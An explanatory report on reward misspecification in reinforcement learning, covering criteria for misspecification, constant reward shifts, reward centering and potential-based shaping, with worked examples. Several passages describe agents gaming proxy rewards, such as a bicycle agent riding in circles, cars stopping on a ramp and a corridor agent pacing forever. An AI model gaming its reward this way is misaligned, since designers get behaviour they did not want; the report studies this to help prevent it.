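# True reward and observed reward: when a changed reward is a misspecified objective

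## True reward, observed reward and three meanings of "misspecified"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and write text. The agent learns what the task is from the reward, so if the reward poorly reflects what the designer wants, the agent can become very good at the wrong thing. Researchers then call the objective misspecified.

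Designers change rewards on purpose, often just to make learning faster, so a gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward its designer had in mind does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. A changed reward can change an agent's behavior without harming anyone, and an agent with a badly mistaken reward can still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Whether a reward is "misspecified" depends on what the word means, and researchers have used at least three meanings.

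### A robot at a fork

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a starting state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

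Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork. It can go left, go right or wait there. From either corridor, one more step takes it to the same mail room, where the run ends. Delivering the mail earns 10, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.5.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards multiplied by powers of γ:

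G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A robot that goes left earns 0 on the first step and 10 on the second, so its return is 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Going right also gives 5. Waiting one step at the fork first cuts the return to 2.5, and waiting forever gives 0. If the policy or the transitions are random, the relevant quantity is the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Here, always going left, always going right, and any coin toss between the two are all optimal. A policy's regret is how much less true return it earns than the best policy. The robot that waits forever has a regret of 5.

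### Why the true reward is usually unwritten

An MDP includes a reward function, but the formalism "provides no information about where this reward function comes from" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017, *Inverse Reward Design*). A designer has to choose one, hoping that an agent that scores well on it will also do well by the designer's own standard.

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The observed reward is the signal the agent receives in training. It is a proxy if someone designed it, or trained a model to produce it, to stand in for the true reward. Any difference between the observed reward and the true reward is a reward shift.

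The robot's true reward fits in one line, but real tasks are rarely that simple. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the true reward as the designer's preferences over outcomes and holds that these are too complex to codify exactly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, assumes that people could in principle write their preferences down as a computer program, given enough time, but are unsure which program would be right until they do the work. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer knows the true reward implicitly. This is probably the most familiar situation, since people recognise a clean room without being able to define one.

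Measurement is a separate obstacle. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system that should serve its users' well-being. Engineers cannot measure well-being from server logs, so they count clicks or hours watched instead.

Designers sometimes shift the reward deliberately, even though they know the true one. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, when the agent wins the game or solves the problem. Until the agent first gets that reward, it has nothing to learn from and acts at random. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how a designer can speed up learning by replacing such a sparse reward with a more informative one.

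### Three criteria

The ranking criterion, the best-policy criterion and the result criterion are this report's own labels, but the ideas behind them are published.

Under the ranking criterion, the observed reward is misspecified if it orders policies differently from the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) define the corresponding equivalence in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards have the same ordering of policies if, for every pair of policies π and π′, J₁(π) > J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Policies that tie under one reward must therefore tie under the other.

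This is a strong requirement, since it covers even comparisons between terrible policies that no one intends to use. It is useful because training can stop at any point. Even an agent that never reaches the best policy moves to policies that the observed reward ranks higher, and the designer would like each move to be an improvement under the true reward too.

Under the best-policy criterion, the observed reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal under it is not optimal under the true reward. Skalse and Abate again use a related but stricter condition, that the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies. The best-policy criterion allows some policies that are optimal under the true reward not to be optimal under the observed one, because a designer who trains an agent to the optimum of the observed reward has no reason to mind losing them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial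 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two rewards with the same ordering of policies always have the same optimal policies, but that the converse is false. A reward that passes the ranking criterion therefore passes the best-policy criterion too.

Under the result criterion, the observed reward is misspecified if the policy the agent learns from it, which need not be optimal, loses true return because of the shift. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, measure loss as regret in true reward, relative to a policy chosen with knowledge of which environment the agent is in. Pan and colleagues train agents on a proxy and score them on the true reward. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, likewise judges a reward by the policy that a given learning algorithm produces from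 it.

An agent trained too briefly on the true reward also has regret, but the reward didn't cause it. Regret "because of the shift" should therefore be measured against what the same learner would have earned with the same training on the true reward.

Benchmarks other than the best policy are possible, and they measure different things. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues object that comparing an agent with the best policy cannot separate a harmful agent from a helpful but imperfect one. They propose comparing with what would have happened if no agent had been deployed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) compares with a chosen reference policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares with the agent's own previous policy, and counts an update as reward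 hacking if it raises observed return while lowering true return. The objection about harm seems right, and it limits what the result criterion can establish. A shift that reduces the robot's earnings from 5 units to 4 is a real loss, but that robot may still be far better than no robot.

The result criterion can disagree with the other two in either direction. Dividing every reward by a million doesn't change the ordering of policies, but a learner whose steps are proportional to the reward would barely move from its starting point. Conversely, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a model can learn faster from a wrong reward than from the right one. They study policy gradient, a family of methods that raises the probability of outputs scoring above the current average. In the simplest version of their model, the push on each output is proportional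 to both its margin over the average and its current probability. A mediocre answer that the model already gives often can therefore gain probability at the expense of an excellent answer that it gives rarely, and training can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. If the proxy scores the mediocre answer too low, the ranking is wrong but the best answer is still on top, and true reward rises faster than it would have if the model had been trained on the true reward itself. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, and the paper's controlled experiments agree with it.

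Published uses of "misspecified" do not follow any one of these criteria. Pan and colleagues built nine proxies across four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They call all nine misspecified, although true reward dropped in only five.

### A bonus for turning right

In the fork example, adding 0.1 to the observed reward for stepping into the right-hand corridor raises the observed return of going right to 5.1, while the observed return of going left stays at 5. A robot trained on the true reward might have settled on going left because of chance events early in training. If it is trained for long enough on the observed reward, it goes right. Every delivery then takes a different route, but the robot's true return is still 5.

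The criteria give different answers here. A policy that turns right with probability p, and otherwise left, has a true return of 5 for every p and an observed return of 5 + 0.1p. These policies are tied under the true reward but strictly ordered under the observed reward, with "always right" at the top, so the observed reward is misspecified under the ranking criterion. It is not misspecified under the best-policy criterion, because the only policy that is optimal under the observed reward is also optimal under the true reward. (The rewards do differ by Skalse and Abate's two-way test, because "always left" is optimal under the true reward but not under the observed reward.) The observed reward is not misspecified under the result criterion either.

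So whether behaviour changes doesn't show whether the objective is misspecified. If the robot had been going right all along, the bonus would have made no visible difference, but it would have changed the ranking just as much. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function, so we can't determine which reward produced an agent's behaviour just by watching it.

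All four combinations occur. In the table, "equivalent" means the two rewards rank policies the same way, and "changed" means the learner behaves differently than it would have with the true reward.

| Observed and true reward | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Unchanged | Someone doubles every reward, and the robot takes the same route. |
| Equivalent | Changed | A bonus for progress preserves the ordering but speeds up learning, so training of a fixed length ends in a different policy. |
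| Not equivalent | Unchanged | The 0.1 bonus goes to a robot that would have gone right anyway. |
| Not equivalent | Changed | The 0.1 bonus moves the robot from the left-hand route to the right-hand one. |

The second row, which is the least intuitive, is based on a remark in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) that two rewards with the same optimal policies may lead a learner to different policies in practice.

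The size of a change in reward is no better a guide than behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that multiplying a reward by a huge positive constant changes its values a lot but preserves its ordering of policies, while flipping the sign of a reward scaled down almost to zero hardly changes the values but reverses the ordering. A small error in one place can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which the agent passes through a stepping stone on the way to its goal, and reaching the goal commits it to a long unrewarded stretch. If the proxy gives even a little reward for the stepping stone, its best policy is to stay there. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a bonus on just three transitions in each of three randomly generated MDPs was enough to put the proxy's optimal policy at the 19th, 12th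 and 17th percentiles of true return. The experimenters chose the bonus to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

### Misspecified for which environment?

The fork example is a weak reason to dismiss the ranking criterion. The criterion classifies the bonus as misspecified even though it didn't reduce the true reward, but that was only because the two routes were exactly equal.

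Suppose the right-hand corridor has a door that jams 15 times in 1,000, ending the run with no delivery. The true return of going right falls to 0.985 × 5 = 4.925. With the bonus, its observed return is 5.025, still more than the 5 for going left, so the robot goes right and loses 0.075 of true return on average. The bonus and the true reward are unchanged, but the observed reward is now misspecified under all three criteria.

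If the door is still faulty but γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, going left has a return of 9, while going right has a true return of 8.865 and an observed return of 8.965. Going left is then best under both rewards, so the observed reward is no longer misspecified by the best-policy criterion. This happens because the bonus arrives one step before the delivery, and a higher γ reduces the advantage of arriving earlier. The observed reward still ranks some policies incorrectly, though. A robot that always leaves by the left but waits at the fork with probability 0.1 at each step has a return of about 8.90 under either reward, which is better than going right under the true reward but worse under the observed one.

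Skalse and Abate (2023) make the general point that two rewards that share an ordering, or a set of optimal policies, in one environment may not share it after the transitions or the discount factor change. They still share it if only the starting state changes, provided the agent can reach every state.

The verdict also depends on which policies are available. If the right-hand corridor is locked, no robot can collect the bonus, so observed and true return agree for every remaining policy. In practice, the learner's capability limits the available policies more often than the environment does. Pan and colleagues simulated cars merging onto a highway, with a true reward that penalised long commutes and a proxy that rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never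 merged. This raised average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised average commute time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck. The road and both rewards were the same for every agent. For four of the nine proxies in the study, true reward dropped suddenly at some capability threshold, so a designer who tested such a proxy only on agents below the threshold would have found nothing wrong with it.

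## A constant added to every reward

The simplest reward shift is a constant shift, which adds the same number c to the reward at every step, whichever action the agent takes. This doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends, but it may change the ranking in a task that the agent can end.

Take an endless task with γ below 1. A run with true rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and true return G has the observed return

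(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …)

Let S be the sum in the last bracket. Multiplying S by γ and adding 1 gives S again, so S = 1 + γS, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). The constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every run, whatever the agent does, so it adds the same amount to every policy's expected return. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, every policy gains 2. The differences between policies don't change, so their ranking doesn't either. The observed reward therefore passes the ranking criterion, so it also passes the best-policy criterion.

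### When the agent can end the episode

Many tasks come in episodes that stop, for example when a game is over or a robot reaches its goal. In an episode of T steps the agent collects c only T times, and the extra return is

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

If all episodes have the same length, this is again the same amount for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same if the length is random, provided the agent's actions can't affect it. If they can, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) gives this as the reason constant shifts can change the optimal policy in episodic tasks.

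For example, suppose a task has two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it was. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, finishing at once has a true return of 1 and waiting forever has a true return of 0.

When a constant c is added to the reward at every step, finishing at once has an observed return of 1 + c, because the agent collects the constant once. Waiting forever has an observed return of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c. Waiting has the higher observed return when 10c > 1 + c, which means c > 1/9. At c = 0.2, the observed returns are 1.2 for finishing and 2 for waiting, so the best policy under the observed reward is never to finish. Its true return is 0, so the loss is 1, the entire true return of the optimal policy.

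The policies in between behave just as neatly. An agent that waits k times and then finishes has a true return of 0.9ᵏ and an observed return of 10c + (1 − 9c) × 0.9ᵏ. For every policy in this task, then,

observed return = 10c + (1 − 9c) × true return

When c is below 1/9, the multiplier is positive and the ranking of policies doesn't change, so the observed reward isn't misspecified under any of the three criteria for an agent that learns the best policy. At exactly 1/9, all policies tie. Above 1/9, the ranking is reversed and the observed reward is misspecified under all three criteria. A constant can therefore be harmless even when episodes can end. In this example, a negative constant is always harmless because finishing at once is already the best policy.

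The constant does harm because it is not added to the steps after the episode ends. We can picture a finished episode as continuing forever in a state where the reward is 0. Adding c to every reward should change that 0 to c, but a program that stops the run never adds it. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, a note on the mathematics of such shifts, gives the example of a grid where the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. If the run stops at the goal, the agent in effect receives 0 at the goal, 0 afterwards and −1 at every other step. The designer may like this because it encourages speed, but it is a different objective from the one that the subtraction seemed to produce.

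The same missing constant appears in the theory of idealised agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) models death as the end of all further experience, which has the same value as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range to between −1 and 0. Death then becomes the best outcome, and the agent seeks it, even though the environment is otherwise unchanged.

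De Asis and colleagues restore the missing rewards by replacing the c on the final step with c/(1 − γ), which equals that step's own c plus the discounted value of all the later ones. In the example with c = 0.2, the final step adds 2 instead of 0.2. Finishing at once is then worth 1 + 2 = 3, and waiting forever is still worth 2. The difference is 1, as it was under the true reward, because every policy gains exactly 2. This repair is a special case of potential shaping, the general rule for adding rewards without changing the ranking of policies. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops. With γ = 1 the constant on the final step would be infinite, so De Asis and colleagues instead leave the ordinary steps alone and apply the constant once, at the end.

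### A grid with two exits

A negative constant can also do harm if there is a bad way to end an episode quickly. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the standard example. An agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. It starts at the bottom left. The top right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square directly below it is an exit with a reward of −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted, and every non-exit square gives a reward of −0.04.

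The chapter then varies the reward for ordinary squares and leaves the exit rewards unchanged. This amounts to adding a constant to every reward, because every policy that eventually leaves would receive the constant at an exit exactly once. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the same ranges for the same grid.

Suppose the true reward is −0.04. The last column of the table gives the expected true return from the starting square for the policy that is optimal in each range. The figure for −0.04 comes from the chapter, and the others can be calculated from the transition probabilities.

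| Observed reward per ordinary square | Optimal policy | Its true return |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 | −0.98 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, even past the −1 exit | 0.691 |
| −0.04 | Mostly take the long way round, away from the −1 exit | 0.705 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, and next to the −1 exit push against a wall until a slip leads away from it | 0.693 |
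| Above 0 | Never leave | Falls without limit |

Six other policies are optimal for other values, by the chapter's count.

Most of the small shifts here reduce the true return only slightly. Adding 0.02 to each step makes the agent too cautious, and it loses about 0.01 of true return. Adding 0.05, only 0.03 more, makes the observed reward per step positive, so the agent stays in the grid forever and loses 0.04 of true return at every step. The effect depends on whether the constant moves the per-step reward across a threshold, and the thresholds depend on the layout of the grid and how often the agent slips.

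### A constant that comes from a formula

A constant can enter the reward without anyone adding it deliberately. In adversarial imitation learning, for example, an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second model, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The agent's reward is high when D is high for its actions.

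Researchers turn D into a reward with one of several formulas, including −log(1 − D), which is positive for any D between 0 and 1, and log D, which is negative over that range. Both rise with D, but they affect episode length differently because ending an episode implicitly gives a reward of 0. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that −log(1 − D) contains a bonus for surviving, since any further step gives more reward than stopping. It also shows that log D contains a penalty for every step, so an agent can gain by ending the episode early.

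Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The discriminator correctly gives the step backwards a reward close to 0, because the expert never made it. But the step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, and the imitator makes it twice. With a reward of about 0.48 for the last step and γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of about 1.06, compared with about 0.77 for the expert's route. The agent therefore does better by looping, even though the discriminator classifies every step as well as it can.

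The effect is large in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues took Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, and replaced the discriminator with one that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every action. The first formula turns this into the same positive reward at every step. With no demonstrations, the agent reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outscored an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. It had learned to stay upright, because falling ends the episode.

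The same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. The formula gives a bonus for every step, which is the wrong incentive when the arm is supposed to finish quickly.

A formula that can give rewards of either sign doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. If the expert's episodes end early, that state gets a high reward. With this change and a more efficient learning algorithm, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues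 also tried adding the discounted sum of all the rewards after the end to the final step's reward, much as De Asis and colleagues later did, but found this much less stable with a learned reward.

The Hopper result shows that the result criterion can mislead. The agent reached a third of the expert's score with a reward that contained no information about the expert, and the formula's built-in constant happened to suit a task that rewards survival. That score might be mistaken for evidence that the learned reward captured part of the task.

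### Same ranking, different learning

So far the constant has done harm by changing which policy is best. It can't do that in an endless task, but it can still change what an agent learns.

Many agents learn to estimate, for each state and action, the return they will get if they take that action and act well afterwards. This estimate is called a Q-value. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value and adjusts that value after seeing the result. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the Q-values, which are typically close to 0 before training.

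Adding a constant c to every reward moves all the correct Q-values by c/(1 − γ) but doesn't move the starting estimates. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, point out that this is equivalent to leaving the rewards alone and starting all the estimates at −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward is like starting every estimate 50 higher. The estimate for an action falls towards its correct value as the agent tries it, while untried actions still look good, so the agent keeps exploring. Adding a positive constant makes untried actions look bad, so the agent sticks to the ones it knows.

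Sun and colleagues tested both positive and negative constants. In five exploration tasks, a standard deep Q-learning agent did better with 0.5 subtracted from every reward. They also studied a method that gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus starts out positive everywhere, so at first it acts like a positive constant, and the agent explored less well with it than without it. When they subtracted 1 or 1.5 from the bonus, it improved exploration. Caution is an advantage in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of old data and can't check its guesses. In that setting, the positive constant improved performance and the negative one made it worse.

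Some of these gains may also come from penalising slowness. In Mountain Car, one of the exploration tasks, an episode stops when the car reaches its goal, so subtracting 0.5 per step penalises slower episodes more, as in the grid with two exits. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from better exploration. Adding a constant is exactly equivalent to changing the starting estimates only if the task continues forever or the repair is applied at the final step.

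Large constants cause a different difficulty. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of three states in which one step gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the correct values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. All three share an offset of 100, and only the small deviations from it show which state is better. An agent has to learn the offset separately for each state, and a 2% error in it is enough to hide the differences the agent needs to choose actions.

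"Reward Centering" proposes subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. If a designer adds c to all rewards, the average also rises by c, so the subtraction removes c. Some methods for training language models similarly cancel constants by subtracting the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score.

Naik and colleagues tested this on an endless task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers. They made five versions by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The speed of ordinary Q-learning differed substantially across the five versions, while Q-learning with centering behaved much the same in all of them. Even without an added constant, ordinary Q-learning produced values of size 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999, compared with about 0.4 and 0.5 with centering.

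Centering can erase the objective in a task that ends. On a grid that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it turns every reward into 0, so all policies become equally good. Naik and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tasks that never end, and De Asis and colleagues devised their final reward to extend it to episodic tasks.

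Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) give the clearest figures on harm in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained four widely used algorithms on each. In the tasks below, a robot that falls loses 10 reward and returns to a starting position, and the task continues, so adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. The table shows the change in performance with the added 100 subtracted, where performance is measured relative to a policy that acts at random. A figure of −100% means that the agent ended up no better than random.

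| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −93% | −96% | −55% | −70% |
| Hopper | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
| Humanoid | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |

Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of 15 tasks and four algorithms, although not every fall was statistically significant. The constant was very large compared with the roughly 4 to 13 per step that agents normally earn in these tasks, so the result doesn't show that a modest offset severely harms performance. With centering, the algorithms were no longer sensitive to the offset.

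In Hopper, the effect of adding a constant to every reward depends on whether a fall ends the episode. If it does, the constant changes which policies are best. If a fall only subtracts 10 from the reward and the task continues, the constant doesn't change how policies rank, and the loss in performance comes from how the algorithm estimates values.

### Is the objective to blame?

The reward with 100 added is not misspecified in Wan and colleagues' tasks under the ranking and best-policy criteria, but it is under the result criterion, at least for these algorithms, because the agents earned less true return than they would have without the shift.

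There is a case for accepting the second verdict. A designer picks a reward to train a particular agent, and knows, or could find out, that common algorithms learn poorly with large offsets. A reward that predictably produces a robot no better than a random one is a bad choice, even if a perfect learner would have succeeded with it, because designers usually don't have a perfect learner.

But the harm comes from how the agent learns, not from a misspecified objective. The −0.5 that helped Sun and colleagues' exploring agents would hinder an agent learning from old data, even if the task and its ranking of policies were identical. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, centering removed the harm even though the 100 stayed in the reward. And in small tasks, where the agent can store a separate value for every state and action, the offset only slows learning, since Naik and colleagues note that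 standard methods still converge to the correct values without centering.

It seems better, then, to treat the result criterion as a test of the reward and the learner together, and to ask what would happen with a better learner. In the endless tasks, a learner that handles offsets well recovers the lost return. In the finish-or-wait task with c = 0.2, a better learner only finds out sooner that waiting yields more reward.

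## A bonus for getting closer to the goal

A constant shift adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does. A designer who wants faster learning usually adds something more informative, such as a bonus for each step toward the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with a simulated bicycle. The agent had to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal, and it had to learn both at once. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On one side of each circle it was approaching the goal and collected reward, and on the other side it was retreating, which cost nothing. (Some later accounts have it circling the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm put the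 circles around the start.)

The same thing can happen to a robot footballer that gets a reward for reaching the ball. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes how the robot may "vibrate" against the ball, touching it again and again without ever trying to score.

The bicycle's reward was misspecified under the result criterion, since the agent learned to ride in circles. Whether it was misspecified under the best-policy criterion is less clear, because riding to the goal might have earned more reward than circling, and a better learner might have learned to do that. Which behavior earns more depends on how large the bonus is compared with the reward for arriving.

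### Pacing in a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor and can step forwards or backwards. Reaching the goal at the end earns 1 and ends the run, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus b for every step towards the goal, including the last one.

On the square before the goal, finishing is worth 1 + b. The agent could instead step back for nothing, step forward for b, and repeat this forever. Pacing has an observed return of

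0 + 0.9b + 0 + 0.9³b + … = 0.9b/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

Pacing has a higher observed return than finishing when 4.74b > 1 + b, that is, when b is above about 0.27. With b = 0.3, the best policy under the observed reward walks almost up to the goal and then paces, which gives a true return of 0.

With b = 0.2, finishing is still best, so the observed reward passes the best-policy criterion. But it fails the ranking criterion for any positive b, because an agent that paces forever has a higher observed return than one that only walks backwards, even though both have a true return of 0.

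The threshold falls quickly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of about 0.021 is enough to stop the agent from finishing. Without discounting, there may be no safe bonus. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an undiscounted example in which each ordinary step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards it. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so every round trip gives 1. The agent can repeat the round trip without limit, so its total reward can exceed any finite reward for reaching the goal.

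### Potential shaping

The obvious fix is to penalize steps away from the goal. If a step toward the goal adds 3 and a step away subtracts 3, a round trip gains nothing from the bonus. According to Parr, the intuition behind the theory is that, without discounting, the additions around any closed loop should sum to 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a rule, called potential shaping, that also works with discounting. The designer chooses a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′.

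Consider a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The additions to its return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, so only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left after n steps. If the task never ends, and if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the whole sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

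The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The derivation never uses the transition probabilities, so this holds in any environment with the same γ. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares it to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the two ends, not on the path. A constant shift is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state. As with constants, Φ must be 0 wherever an episode stops.

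In the corridor, let Φ be −0.3 times the number of squares to the goal. Finishing from the last square adds 0.3 to the reward. Stepping back from that square adds 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.3 = −0.24, and stepping forward again adds 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.6 = 0.33. The table shows what the agent earns from the last square under different shifts.

| Change to the reward | Finish at once | Pace forever | Advantage of finishing |
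|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 for each step forward | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 for each step forward | 1.3 | 1.42 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 for each step forward, −0.3 for each step back | 1.3 | −0.16 | 1.46 |
| Potential shaping | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Only potential shaping leaves the difference at exactly 1. Pacing does earn 0.3, but so does every other way of spending the run.

The fourth row shows what happens when a designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and forgets the γ. Parr notes that people sometimes skip the discount in practice. Skipping it does no harm here, but it isn't safe in general, because it adds a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to potential shaping for every state the agent enters. Suppose the last square also has a door to a side room with a potential of 2, and Φ is 0 everywhere else. Without the γ, the agent gets 2 for entering the room and loses nothing by staying there, which is better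 than the 1 it would get at the goal. With the γ, it gets 1.8 for entering and loses 0.2 on every step that it stays. The discounted losses add up to 1.8, so entering the room and staying there is worth 0, as it was under the true reward.

### What a potential does to learning

Klassen gives a second proof that is more useful for understanding learning. Potential shaping lowers the correct Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and the gaps between the actions' Q-values don't change. The same shift applies to the Q-values of any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the true reward.

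The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally. In the corridor, V* is 1 on the last square, 0.9 on the one before it, then 0.81, and so on. If the designer uses it as the potential, every step forward earns 0, including the one into the goal, and every step back earns a negative reward, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act perfectly.

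A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ has to be an estimate of it. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares per step, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that amount. In another grid, where the agent had to visit numbered flags in order, they scaled an estimate of the journey's length by the share of flags left.

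Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose starting Q-values are higher by Φ. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. Sun and colleagues use the special case where Φ is constant, in which shifting the reward by a constant is equivalent to changing the starting estimates. A good potential helps in the same way as good starting Q-values. As Parr points out, a bad one can slow learning and lead the agent to explore useless places, though the optimal policy remains the same. If training stops early, a badly chosen potential can therefore fail the result criterion while passing the other two.

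In practice, potential shaping may help more with tuning than with speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary bonuses for teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run. Potential shaping sped up learning only slightly, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the added terms. This is consistent with the corridor example, where an ordinary bonus stops working at 0.27 but a potential can have any scale without changing the best policy. Even so, most successful robot learning has relied on ordinary bonuses, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

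### Can any other bonus be safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if a bonus does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the policy that is best with the bonus may be suboptimal under the original reward "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

The reason is easiest to see with an idea from Jenner and colleagues. They call a reward conservative if any two endless paths from the same state earn the same discounted total. Suppose a bonus F is conservative, and write −Φ(s) for the total it pays on every path from s. A path that begins with a step from s to s′ earns F(s, a, s′) on that step, where a is the action, and then the total for s′ multiplied by γ. So

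−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

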